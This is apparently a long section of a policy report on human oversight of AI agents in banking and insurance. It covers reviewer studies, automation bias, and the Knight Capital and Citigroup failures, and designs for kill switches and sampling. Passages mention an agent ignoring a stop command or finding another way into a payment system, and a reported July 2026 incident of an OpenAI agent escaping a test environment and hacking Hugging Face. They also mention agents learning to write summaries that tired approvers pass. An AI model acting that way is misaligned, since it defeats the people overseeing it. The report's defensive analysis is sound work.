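
The volume of actions AI agents take makes human oversight harder. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told a European Central Bank forum in June 2026 that relying on a person in the loop for every agent action was "unlikely to be realistic", as Seers (2026) reports for Reuters. Her speech, *Agents of change*, concerned the stability of the financial system. Seers presents it as a possible change of direction, because the Bank had insisted for years that existing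 frameworks were sufficient and Breeden raised the prospect of AI-specific rules.

People in the industry had raised similar concerns with the Bank of England some months before. Its *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that participants thought agents challenged the whole concept of a human in the loop. Several expected the traditional way of validating models, which depends on understanding how inputs lead to outputs, to become unsustainable as agents spread. The Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record members' view that keeping a person in the loop may come under increasing strain. Many of these participants work for firms that would save money if supervisors asked for fewer approvals, so their agreement with the officials isn't independent evidence that approvals fail.

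The industry also wanted the Financial Stability Board's practices to remain flexible. FSB's *Summary of document history* (2026) lists bank associations from the US, Germany and Spain, US property insurers and the AI Standards Lab among the respondents to the draft. The Global Financial Markets Association welcomed the board's work but asked it not to let the practices and case studies become prescriptive (GFMA, 2026). That request is reasonable for a document covering both a global bank and a small insurer, but a firm that chooses its own approval triggers can choose ones that rarely apply.

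One argument for guaranteeing a human decision is that a well-run process may produce fewer errors overall, but it doesn't help the customer it gets wrong unless somebody considers their circumstances. A bank's model might refuse a nurse a loan because her income fell last year, without data showing that she was on maternity leave and has gone back to work. She could explain this to an underwriter, but under a rule that only makes the bank responsible for its process, she has to hope that the bank or its supervisor eventually notices the pattern.

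Customers can also enforce a right to human involvement themselves. Supervisors have limited staff and look at a small part of what firms do, whereas every refused customer knows about at least one decision. But most people never challenge a refusal, as the Medicare Advantage figures showed, so guaranteeing human involvement before a refusal takes effect would protect many people who wouldn't appeal.

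A guaranteed human decision can become a formality, and a hurried approval may be worse than none if it makes a refusal look considered. Ben Green (2022) makes a similar objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He examined 41 policies and argued that they rely on people for oversight they often can't provide, which gives faulty systems undeserved legitimacy. Green proposes that an agency justify using the algorithm at all, and show that the proposed oversight works, before it adopts either. The policies he examined concern governments, but a bank could apply the same test before assigning an underwriter to review credit scores.

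The two sides are partly talking about different actions. Breeden objects to having a human approve all of an agent's actions, most of which are steps such as opening a file or requesting a document. Defenders of a guaranteed human decision are mainly worried about refusals and other serious outcomes. At the invented household insurer described earlier, refusals and closures without full payment were 90 of the agent's 1,000 daily actions. The insurer could guarantee a handler's decision on those 90 without making the other 910 wait, and still put a senior manager in charge of the whole process. Supervisors' doubts are a good reason not to rely on the handler as the only safeguard, but a much weaker reason to remove the handler from refusals.

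### Who answers for a wrong decision

Suppose a claims handler confirms an AI's proposal to refuse a £9,000 claim for storm damage that the policy covered. The insurer owes the customer the money, whoever made the mistake. The same is true if the AI refused the claim by default and a supervisor missed it on a list of several hundred. In both cases the customer complains to the insurer, and in Britain can then take the complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service free of charge.

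The firm therefore remains legally responsible whichever form of oversight it chooses. The Financial Stability Board's June draft states that the firm and the individuals in charge remain ultimately accountable even when AI does most of the monitoring of other AI. A contract might let an insurer recover some of its loss from the AI supplier, but the customer doesn't have to wait for that recovery.

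Inside the firm, responsibility is harder to assign. British conduct rules require most employees of banks and insurers to act with due skill, care and diligence, so the FCA could in principle act against the handler as well as a senior manager. Handlers breach the rule only if they are personally at fault, judged by what was reasonable in the circumstances. A handler who made a wrong decision after ten minutes with the file and a clear view of the policy would have a much weaker defence than one who had a target of 400 files a day and only the AI's summary to read.

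The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, blame often falls on a human operator who had limited control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's "moral crumple zone", the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system's reputation and the organisation behind it.

Elish drew the idea from accidents such as the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a control panel light suggested that it had closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. Early accounts put much of the blame on the operators. Elish also examined the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high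 altitude, which automation had given them little chance to practise. Investigators found serious mistakes by the crew, but cockpit design and years of reliance on automation had contributed to them.

These case studies come from nuclear power and aviation, so they can't show how often the same thing happens in finance. The lawsuits against Cigna and UnitedHealth suggest the opposite, because they concern the companies' promises and procedures rather than each doctor's conduct. Customers generally have little reason to sue a handler who has less money than the insurer.

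Elish's argument better describes what may happen before a case reaches court. When an insurer finds a bad refusal, the file will show which handler approved it and when. The managers who set the daily target, bought the model and decided what appears on the handler's screen may not be recorded there. Disciplining the handler is then the easiest response, but the next handler will have the same 400 files.

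Under both designs, the human risks being blamed for a bad decision. An approver can be blamed for signing it, while a supervisor on the loop, who hasn't signed anything, may be accused of having had hours to stop it. Blaming the supervisor can be more unfair, because a person with several hundred payments on a list may never have opened the one that went wrong.

The Financial Stability Board's draft suggests documenting who is responsible at each stage of a system's life, for example in a responsibility matrix. This helps only if the matrix includes the people who set the conditions for review. For the refused storm claim, the insurer would need to record who chose the target of 400 files, who approved the summary screen and who clicked "confirm". It should also keep a copy of what the handler saw. Then, if the summary left out the policy page covering storm damage, an investigator can start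 with the person who approved the screen.

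## Do human reviewers catch the AI's mistakes?

Reviewers catch some of an AI system's mistakes, but they also overturn outputs that were right, and they can add or remove bias against groups of customers. A firm has to measure all three effects, because reviewers can catch a fair share of mistakes and still make the overall results worse.

Suppose an insurer's AI proposes 1,000 claim decisions and gets 50 of them wrong. The claims handlers catch 30 of the 50, a catch rate of 60%. They also wrongly overturn 4% of the 950 correct decisions, which is 38. The 20 missed errors and 38 new ones leave 58 wrong decisions, eight more than without the review. The table shows how the same handlers would change the number of errors from a less accurate system and a more accurate one.

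| AI's errors in 1,000 decisions | Errors caught (60%) | Correct decisions overturned (4%) | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 120 | 32 | 112 |
| 50 | 30 | 38 | 58 |
| 10 | 6 | 40 | 44 |

With the same skill, the handlers nearly halve the errors of the worst system and more than quadruple the errors of the best. But these counts give every error equal weight. If the 30 errors the handlers catch are wrongful refusals of storm claims and the 38 they add are small overpayments, the review may still be worth doing.

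Studies of real loans compare later defaults or profits instead of counting errors, because nobody knows whether a lending decision is right when it is made. Researchers have studied claims handlers, fraud analysts and alert reviewers much less than loan officers, probably because it is seldom clear, even later, whether refusing a claim or closing an alert was correct. Most of the evidence from finance is therefore about lending and may not apply to insurance claims.

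### Lenders who can change the AI's answer

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested what happens when lenders get more freedom to depart from an AI's recommendation. The lenders were 428 companies that let business customers pay for goods later. A credit-scoring firm, Credit2B, gave them a risk score and a recommended credit limit for each customer. The researchers randomly chose half of the companies to also receive a slider for raising or lowering the limit.

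Over the next two months, payment defaults fell 13% more among the companies with the slider than among those without it. The companies with the slider moved credit between customers, making many small cuts and fewer, larger increases, without lending more overall.

The study is good evidence that people can improve on a model, but it measured a milder outcome than "default" suggests: the share of a customer's balance that went from current to as much as 30 days late. Many late payers eventually pay. The companies without the slider also had some freedom to ignore the AI, so the experiment compares more discretion with less and doesn't show how the AI would have done alone. Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board, although random assignment limits how much this could have affected the result.

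The lending process at one Chinese online lender is closer to an approval gate. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) examines 18,490 loans the lender made to small businesses in 2024. The lender's AI recommends whether to approve each application and on what terms. A loan officer then talks to the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision.

The officers' changes raised the estimated profit on 52% of the loans, but across all the loans they lowered it by about 0.5% of the amount lent, because the officers' mistakes cost more than their good changes gained. Even after the researchers capped the most extreme results, the worst change lost 27% of the amount lent, while the best gained 11%.

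The 0.5% figure doesn't show whether the officers caught the AI's errors. For 61% of these loans, the AI had recommended refusal and the officer approved the loan anyway. For those loans, the study compares the officer's terms with the terms the AI would have offered, not with the result of refusing. It also leaves out every application that an officer turned down, so it doesn't count any bad loans that the AI approved and an officer stopped.

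The lender had wanted its officers to disagree with the AI. The AI had made every decision from 2021 until mid-2023, when a cap on interest rates stopped it from charging risky borrowers more. It then refused so many applicants that the business stopped growing, so the lender brought people back to approve some of them.

Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, ran a field experiment on investment advice with a large European savings bank. Giving a human banker the final say over the AI's advice did not reduce its quality, and customers were more likely to follow that advice than advice from the AI alone. This helps customers when the advice is good, but it also means more of them will act on a mistake that the AI and the banker both make.

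### Underwriters compared with a machine

A reviewer's judgment also depends on how well they would decide without the AI. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, measured this at one of the ten largest US car lenders, which launched an automated underwriting system in 2013. The lender randomly assigned half of about two million applications to the system and half to its human underwriters, and made about 140,000 loans.

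The system's loans earned 10.2% more profit (2.7 percentage points, from a base of 26.4%) and had a 6.8% lower default rate (1.6 percentage points). The system also charged borrowers about 0.44 percentage points more interest, so some of the extra profit may have come from the higher rates rather than better judgment of risk.

Slides that Jansen and colleagues presented in 2021 show one way the underwriters went wrong. The lender had stricter conditions for risky borrowers borrowing more than 125% of the car's value. Underwriters were competing with other lenders for the dealers' business, and they favoured risky borrowers just under that threshold, where they could offer a better price. Among loans just under the threshold, those from the automated system had a default rate 8 percentage points lower after three years than those from underwriters.

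These underwriters made decisions in place of the machine and didn't review its work, so the experiment can't show how often reviewers catch its mistakes. People matched the system on simple, low-risk loans but fell behind on risky and complex ones. This raises a problem for layered oversight, because a bank that lets its AI decide the easy applications and escalates the difficult ones may be sending people the cases where they do worst.

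### Whether reviewers correct a biased AI

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would stop an AI from discriminating. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in banking or human resources in Germany and Italy. Participants saw 12 pairs of applicants. The bankers chose whom to lend to, and the human resources staff chose whom to hire.

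The applicants were real people who had earlier taken part in a paid task. In the lending version, each borrower received a stake worth about €4, which the game tripled, and then decided how much to return. The bankers' pay depended on how much one of the borrowers they chose had returned, so they had a reason to choose well.

About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told both AI groups which kind of AI they had, and warned the group with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

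The warning did not change how much the professionals relied on the AI. They followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Professionals deciding alone favoured women over men. Those using the fair AI showed no such bias, while those using the generic AI were biased against women. The fair AI did not reduce bias based on nationality.

The professionals ignored much of the AI's useful advice but still took on some of its bias. Even when it graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by following either AI every time, and those who had an AI earned no more than those who decided alone.

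For lending, the generic AI was also more accurate than the other AI, at 92% against 85%, although the researchers had no separate data to test them on. A banker paid by results therefore had a financial reason to follow the generic AI, even though it discriminated. In follow-up interviews with Gaudeul and colleagues, 13 participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

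The stakes were a few euros and nobody risked a discrimination claim, so bankers might be more careful at work. But the experiment shows that a reviewer who knows an AI is biased won't necessarily correct for it. In a summary, EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. To find out whether its lending is fair, a bank has to compare final decisions across groups, because testing the model won't reveal any bias its underwriters add.

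### How these results compare with other fields

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). The experiments covered many fields, including medicine and detecting fake reviews. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two, human or AI, working alone. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, which is fairly small.

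People and AI together tended to do better than either alone when people were better at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Combinations also did worse on tasks where somebody had to choose between options, as most reviewers of claims and loans do, than on tasks such as writing.

The experiments in that analysis date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI systems have improved greatly since then. If the pattern still holds, better AI makes it harder for a reviewer to improve on its decisions, as in the table at the start of this section. The Chinese lender's results from 2024 fit the pattern fairly well. Its officers worked with a model that used more than 20,000 variables and, on average, slightly reduced profits.

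But a bank may be glad to have a reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy but prevents one disastrous payment a year. Experiments with a few dozen ordinary cases per person can't measure that benefit.

### Why errors get past people

Automation bias is the best-known reason human reviewers miss an AI's mistakes. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists gave the right grade 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 45% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figure fell from 80% to 20%.

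Whether reviewers catch a mistake depends partly on whether they see the AI's answer before or after they read the file. A claims handler who reads the claim first can compare their own opinion with the AI's. A handler who first sees "Refuse: damage caused by wear" is likely to read the file for signs of wear, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Most approval screens show the AI's answer first to save time.

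The same person can rely on the AI too much in some cases and too little in others, so automation bias is compatible with the Joint Research Centre's finding that professionals relied on the AI too little. A loan officer might accept a wrong score because it looks plausible, and an hour later reject a correct one because the applicant made a good impression. If a bank told its staff to trust the AI less, they would catch more errors but also overturn more correct decisions, so they need some way to tell which of the AI's outputs are wrong.

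Rare errors are harder to catch than common ones. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target object. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. At its reported 99% accuracy, Suncorp's claims workflow would give a handler about one error in every 100 claims, so the handler would usually have agreed with many correct results before seeing a wrong one.

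Crosman (2026) reports in *Another potential AI problem* that bank executives are starting to worry about bored employees missing the mistakes of AI models that are usually right.

Time pressure and targets make the problem worse. Chen and colleagues found that loan officers contributed less to profits at peak hours and in the half-hour before dinner, but these effects were small, about 0.2 to 0.4% of the amount lent. Incentives had larger effects, with officers doing worse when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues and late on Fridays, when weekly targets were due. They also did worse with applicants they had a personal connection to.

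Complexity had some of the largest effects. Officers added less when the borrower also had loans elsewhere or came from an industry the officer didn't know. Complexity and tiredness together explained more of the variation in the officers' results than targets, personal connections and private information combined. These are correlations, so they don't prove that moving a difficult case from Friday evening to Monday morning would improve the decision, but a lender could easily test that.

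At the extreme, there is no time to look at all, as with the refusals that Cigna's doctors reportedly signed unread.

### Whether overseeing AI makes people worse at it

The causes above would affect a reviewer on their first day. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that the work also damages reviewers over time.

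They argue that an AI agent produces plans, messages and actions faster than a person can follow, and keeps asking for permission to continue. People get tired of these requests and stop reading them closely. They also stop doing the underlying work, so they lose the knowledge needed to spot a mistake. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem in factories and cockpits in 1983. Operators of a reliable automatic system get little practice, but have to take over when something unusual happens.

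Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If a developer trains an agent on people's approvals, and tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, the agent may learn to write smooth summaries. An insurer that retrained its claims agent on its handlers' approvals could end up with files that are easier to approve but no more accurate. This is a prediction, and the paper doesn't document a case.

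The paper's evidence comes from outside finance. In one study it cites, experienced software developers assumed that a coding agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Another measured brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI help, and a third looked at doctors who received repeated computer alerts. The developers are the closest to a bank's reviewers because they were checking an agent's work, while the essay writers were using AI to do their own.

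Some of the strongest evidence for loss of skill comes from medicine. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 experienced doctors in Poland who had begun to use AI during colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of patients when they worked without it. The study wasn't randomised, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the fall.

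Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that authorising an agent's actions demands more attention than judging search results. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't show how quickly reviewers get worse or whether a few hours of unassisted work each week would prevent it. A direct test would be to track the same claims handlers' catch rates for a year, for example with planted errors.

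A firm can lose skill even if no individual does. When the Chinese lender brought back loan officers after two and a half years of full automation, its former officers did not return, so it had to use new recruits. A bank that expects to need human underwriters in a crisis has to keep some working in the meantime.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

A trading error at Citigroup shows that an approval step can fail even when the system has detected the problem. No AI made the mistake, so the case is evidence only about the approval step.

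On 2 May 2022, a trader in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for the value. This created an order worth $444 billion. The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' financial soundness, described the error in notices published in May 2024.

The system responded with a pop-up containing 711 warnings. Only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling, and the trader dismissed the whole list without reading the rest. Separate automatic limits blocked $255 billion of the order, but the remaining $189 billion went to a program to sell in portions over the day. The program sold $1.4 billion of shares on European exchanges before the trader cancelled the order. The two regulators fined the firm a total of £61.6 million.

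By the causal test, the trader was in the loop at the pop-up, but the trader's click did not stop any of the order. The automatic limits stopped more than half of it. The trader then did better on the loop, cancelling the order while the program was still selling. This was possible only because the program sold gradually, which left part of the order to cancel.

The number of warnings probably made each one less useful. A trader who regularly sees long lists of minor warnings learns to dismiss them, and a list of 711 looks much like a list of 200. A single message reading "This order is worth $444 billion" would have been much harder to miss. The FCA also criticised the lack of a limit that would have rejected the whole basket.

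The case is weaker evidence about a second reviewer, because the trader was checking their own order, and people who believe they typed the right number are unlikely to notice a wrong one. A colleague under the maker-checker rule might have caught the error. The case is also a single failure that became public because it was expensive. Regulators don't issue notices about approval steps that work, so the case can't show how often traders heed their warnings.

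An AI agent's approval screen could easily have the same fault. If an agent lists 60 checks on a £9,000 claim and only number 43 failed, a handler may approve the payment without seeing the failure.

### When reviewers add value

Reviewers help most when they have information the model lacks. In the slider experiment, lenders with more discretion reduced defaults mainly among private companies that had no social media accounts. For listed companies, and for private ones that used social media, it made no detectable difference. Costello and colleagues infer that the model already had enough information about those companies.

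The private information was often ordinary. One customer had promised a supplier that it would pay eventually, because the supplier had given it 45 days' credit from the start. At the Chinese lender, officers added more when their notes mentioned things like a borrower's position in a supply chain, a relative's willingness to help repay, or the story behind a lawsuit.

For now, a claims handler who can phone the plumber and ask why the invoice is so high has an advantage over the AI. This advantage may shrink, because models that can already read social media may later be able to read the officer's notes or interview the applicant.

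People can also do better than automated systems when conditions change suddenly. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) examined 179,968 car loans from the finance arms of Nissan and Volkswagen in the US. These lenders became much more likely to use automated underwriting at certain credit scores, so Khoei could compare similar borrowers on either side of those cutoffs. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, automated and human-underwritten loans had similar default rates. Afterwards, automated loans were 14.3 percentage points more likely to default within three years.

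Khoei attributes the gap to models trained on data from normal times. Emergency payments and postponed debts had left many borrowers with better credit scores than their finances justified. Human underwriters responded by making smaller, shorter loans, while the automated systems kept lending as before. The gap narrowed later, probably because the lenders had updated their models.

Only 2.7% of loans in the sample defaulted within three years, so the 14.3-point difference can't describe a typical loan. It is an estimate for the minority of borrowers whose underwriting method depended on which side of the line they fell. The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size, and Khoei found a similar pattern when comparing fully automated lenders with those that used both methods.

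Even the lenders that had kept human underwriters could send them only somewhat more applications during the pandemic, because the underwriters were already busy and hiring was slow. An insurer that plans to switch off its AI after a severe storm and rely on claims handlers would have the same problem.

Khoei's result and the earlier car loan experiment suggest that "difficult" is too vague a reason to escalate a case. An application with an unusual mixture of debts and income is difficult because there is a lot to calculate, and a good model will probably do that better than a person. An underwriter's time is better spent on an application from an airline pilot in April 2020, which is difficult because past data is a poor guide to the pilot's future income. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, similarly concluded from a 2025 case study of lending that human judgment matters most in ambiguous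 cases.

ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question the AI's recommendations instead of automatically accepting them. The improvement in fairness is more hopeful than the Joint Research Centre's finding that people followed the AI even when they knew it was biased. One possible explanation is that people who are warned about bias aren't asked to do anything about it.

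The firm's incentives also affect how well reviewers decide. In July 2024, the Chinese lender began to judge its officers explicitly on how many of their loans defaulted, as well as on how many they approved. Private information then improved their decisions more, and personal connections did less harm. But complex cases and tiredness did more harm than before, perhaps because the new policy gave the officers more to think about and no more time.

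Some overrides that look like mistakes may be deliberate. In the slider experiment, lenders with more discretion had worse payment records among customers that many suppliers were competing for, but their total orders grew 68% more than those of the other lenders. They may have knowingly accepted late payments in exchange for sales. A model trained only to predict late payment would never recommend doing so. To tell a bad override from a commercial decision, a firm has to ask reviewers to record their reasons before anyone knows how the loan turned out.

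## Can people supervise AI that acts without waiting for them?

People can supervise an AI system that acts on its own if they can stop it before the losses become serious. They need a signal that something is wrong, someone who understands the signal, the authority to act, and a way to stop the system in time.

Suppose that at 9 a.m. an insurer's AI claims agent starts paying plumbers twice, wasting £2,000 an hour. A handler notices at noon, takes an hour to work out what is happening and another hour to find a manager authorised to switch the agent off. By then the insurer has lost £10,000. It can absorb that loss, but in stock trading a delay of even a few minutes can cost millions.

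In finance, trading has the longest history of using software that acts without waiting for people. ABA Banking Journal's *Hsu* (2024) reports that Michael Hsu, then acting head of the OCC, compared banks' adoption of AI with the growth of electronic trading. In both, the technology first informed people's decisions, then worked alongside people, and finally acted for them.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

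Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a fault in its order router cost it more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission reconstructed the events in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

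The router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg was supposed to keep sending small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and didn't retest Power Peg. After the move, Power Peg would keep sending orders even when the customer's order was complete.

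In July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. No colleague checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

The first signal came at about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, when an internal system began emailing staff about the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30, and nobody acted on them. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts and staff generally didn't read them, so they weren't much of a warning, though it is easy to blame the staff in hindsight.

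When the market opened, the eighth server began sending orders without stopping. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second.

Senior staff noticed a large position building up in an account that held trades the system couldn't match to customers' orders. They couldn't quickly tell where it came from, because the account collected trades from several sources. Their monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit or raise automatic alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

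The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't stop any orders. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, counting both shares bought and shares sold short. At the average pace, it would have passed $2 million in about a second. A limit that low might have interrupted normal business, but even an automatic stop at $100 million would have halted the router in well under a minute.

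Knight also had no procedure for when staff should disconnect a faulty system. Its technology team looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

Undoing the latest change made things worse here because the team had misunderstood the fault, though it is a sensible first response to many software faults. Disconnecting the router wouldn't have required anyone to understand the fault.

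Knight had an earlier, smaller warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate live quotes, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight restricted the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but didn't broadly review whether its other systems could send bad orders.

The case is good evidence about supervision, though not about how AI fails. The router was ordinary software, but the people watching had the same problem they would have had with an AI agent. The OCC likewise warns bank examiners that a simple rules-based agent able to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents.

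### Limits that work faster than people

In November 2010, the SEC had adopted a rule against this kind of failure. Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, requires brokers to have controls that prevent orders from exceeding preset credit or capital limits for each customer and for the firm as a whole. The controls must also be designed to stop orders with an abnormal price or size and orders that look like duplicates.

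These controls have to act before an order reaches the market. Knight relied partly on a screen that couldn't meet that requirement because it showed positions after the trades had happened.

The rule also makes brokers review their controls at least once a year, and the chief executive has to certify that they comply. Knight's chief executive instead certified that the firm had "processes" to comply. The SEC accepted that the wording was a mistake, but the episode shows that a signature can reveal little about whether a control works.

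The SEC's press release on the settlement (SEC, 2013) describes the case as the first enforcement action under the rule. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of what it had lost on the trades. The missing controls included a comparison of the orders leaving the router with those entering it. That comparison requires no AI and would have shown millions of orders going out for 212 coming in.

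An EU regulation that has applied since January 2018 (Delegated Regulation 2017/589) sets more specific requirements for supervising trading algorithms. The trader in charge of an algorithm and an independent risk function must both monitor it in real time. Their systems must generate alerts within five seconds of a relevant event. Firms also need a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders across all trading venues. Compliance staff must always have access to it or be able to reach someone who does.

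Cancelling unexecuted orders would have left Knight holding the shares it had already bought, and the router would have kept sending new orders unless someone also stopped it.

Another EU control suits Knight's fault better. After a trading strategy has run a set number of times, the system must switch itself off until a designated employee turns it back on. Trading therefore stops at the limit even if nobody is paying attention, and oversight changes from human-on-the-loop to human-in-the-loop.

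### What carries over to AI agents

US bank examiners have begun asking about similar controls for AI. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reports that examiners from the OCC and the Federal Reserve ask banks whether they have kill switches for their AI systems and which employees may step in during a failure. The agencies haven't required particular practices.

An insurer could adopt many of the safeguards Knight lacked. Its software can cap total payments and check each payment against an open claim. A second engineer can check every change to the agent's model or instructions. On each shift, a named employee can be allowed to stop the agent without first finding the cause of a problem or asking a manager, and can practise doing so.

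The stop should also work without the agent's cooperation. A message telling an agent to stop works only if the agent obeys it. Withdrawing the agent's access to the payment system is safer, although it may find another way in. The Express Tribune links policymakers' concern about AI evading safeguards to a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

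Numerical limits are less useful for many of an agent's decisions. Software can recognise a share order with an absurd price or size, but a letter wrongly refusing a £600 claim may look like any other refusal. Knight's losses were also visible within minutes, whereas an insurer may never hear from a customer whose claim it wrongly refused.

Firms can also monitor which tools and data an agent uses, as the Financial Stability Board suggests in its June draft. If a claims agent starts opening the records of customers who haven't made a claim, something is probably wrong even if every payment looks normal.

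Stopping an agent can do harm too. A trading firm that switches off an algorithm mostly loses business, though it may be stuck with a risky position. An insurer that switches off its claims agent in January may leave families without heating. The agent could also have cancelled one plumber but not yet booked another, so staff need a list of its unfinished work as well as a way to switch it off.

A gradual return to human control avoids some of this harm if the firm decides in advance what will trigger the return. The Financial Stability Board suggests basing the triggers on performance or users' requests. For example, if staff have to reverse more than 1% of a day's payments, the agent could keep preparing payments but need approval for each one.

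### How many errors get past a sample

People can check a random sample of the agent's actions for errors that no limit detects. The number of errors that get through depends on the share of actions people check, *s*, and on their catch rate, *d*.

Each error has a probability of *s* × *d* of being in the sample and being noticed. On average, the number of errors up to and including the first one caught is therefore:

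1 / (*s* × *d*)

This is the same calculation as for rolling a die. The chance of a six is 1/6, so it takes six rolls on average to get one.

If reviewers check 2% of payments and notice 60% of the errors they see, the chance of catching any given error is 0.02 × 0.6 = 1.2%. On average, they catch their first error after about 83 have occurred (1/0.012). If each error costs €300, the bank has lost about €25,000 by then.

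The agent's error rate doesn't appear in the formula, because correct payments don't affect how many errors it takes to find one. But with a higher error rate, the 83 errors happen sooner. The table shows this for an agent that makes 1,000 payments a day, assuming reviewers check the sampled payments immediately.

| Share of payments that are wrong | Errors a day | Average time to the first catch | Average loss by then |
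|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 83 days | €25,000 |
| 1% | 10 | 8 days | €25,000 |
| 10% | 100 | Less than a day | €25,000 |

Sampling is therefore a slow and unpredictable way to find a rare fault. Half the time, reviewers catch at least one of the first 58 errors, but there is a 5% chance that they miss all of the first 248, which would cost more than €74,000.

The bank also keeps losing money from the time a reviewer first catches an error until someone stops the agent. If that takes two days, an agent making 10 errors a day costs another €6,000, and one making 100 a day another €60,000. Correcting a single payment and moving on to the next doesn't stop the agent, so the procedure has to make someone ask whether other payments have the same fault.

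The household insurer in the earlier example randomly checks one in 29 of the actions that its other rules don't pick out. With a 60% catch rate in those checks, the first misread invoice it catches would be about the 48th on average. If the agent pays £900 instead of £90 each time, the overpayments would total about £39,000 by then.

The formula assumes independent random sampling, meaning that every error has the same chance of being checked and noticed, whatever happened to the others. Checking only Monday's payments breaks this assumption, because a fault that appears on Tuesday goes unseen for six days.

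Reviewers may also miss every error of one type, which an average catch rate doesn't show. Suppose 60% of errors are wrong amounts, which reviewers always catch, and 40% involve doctored photographs, which they always miss. Their average catch rate is 60%, but if a new fault makes the agent accept doctored photographs, they won't find it however many payments they check. Planting both kinds of error in the sample would show which kind they miss.

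A firm can also check more of the decisions that matter most. Raising the sample of refused claims from 2% to 20% would cut the average from 83 errors to about eight, at the same catch rate.

### What the checking is like

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-month study of people reviewing samples of an AI's work at a German university. Eight tutors supervised an AI assistant that helped 159 students with statistics exercises. Each tutor had to review at least five anonymised conversations a week and write feedback on the assistant's behaviour.

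The assistant answered students without waiting for the tutors, who were on the loop, reviewing its work afterwards. The researchers attended 12 weekly meetings, ran two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires. The tutors found the workload mostly tolerable and felt they had enough freedom in how they did it. But they disliked the repetition, felt isolated from the students and each other, and couldn't see whether their feedback changed anything.

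Faas and colleagues then added a filter that let tutors choose which conversations to review, which made the work more interesting. Tutors also liked a new feature for sharing conversations with each other, but they remained unsure whether their work mattered.

The lecturer reasonably wanted to assess the quality of the tutors' feedback before letting it affect students, so the researchers used it to update the assistant only once. A better screen couldn't make up for that. A bank could avoid the same problem by telling reviewers when an error they found led engineers to correct other payments.

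The study is small, and it examined how the tutors experienced the work, not how many of the assistant's mistakes they caught. Tutors with a few conversations a week had a much easier job than an employee who checks payments all day, but if they found the work repetitive, the employee probably will too.

If a bank copied the filter, reviewers choosing their own cases would tend to pick the interesting ones, so the sampling formula would no longer apply. The bank could assign part of each reviewer's work at random and let the reviewer choose the rest.

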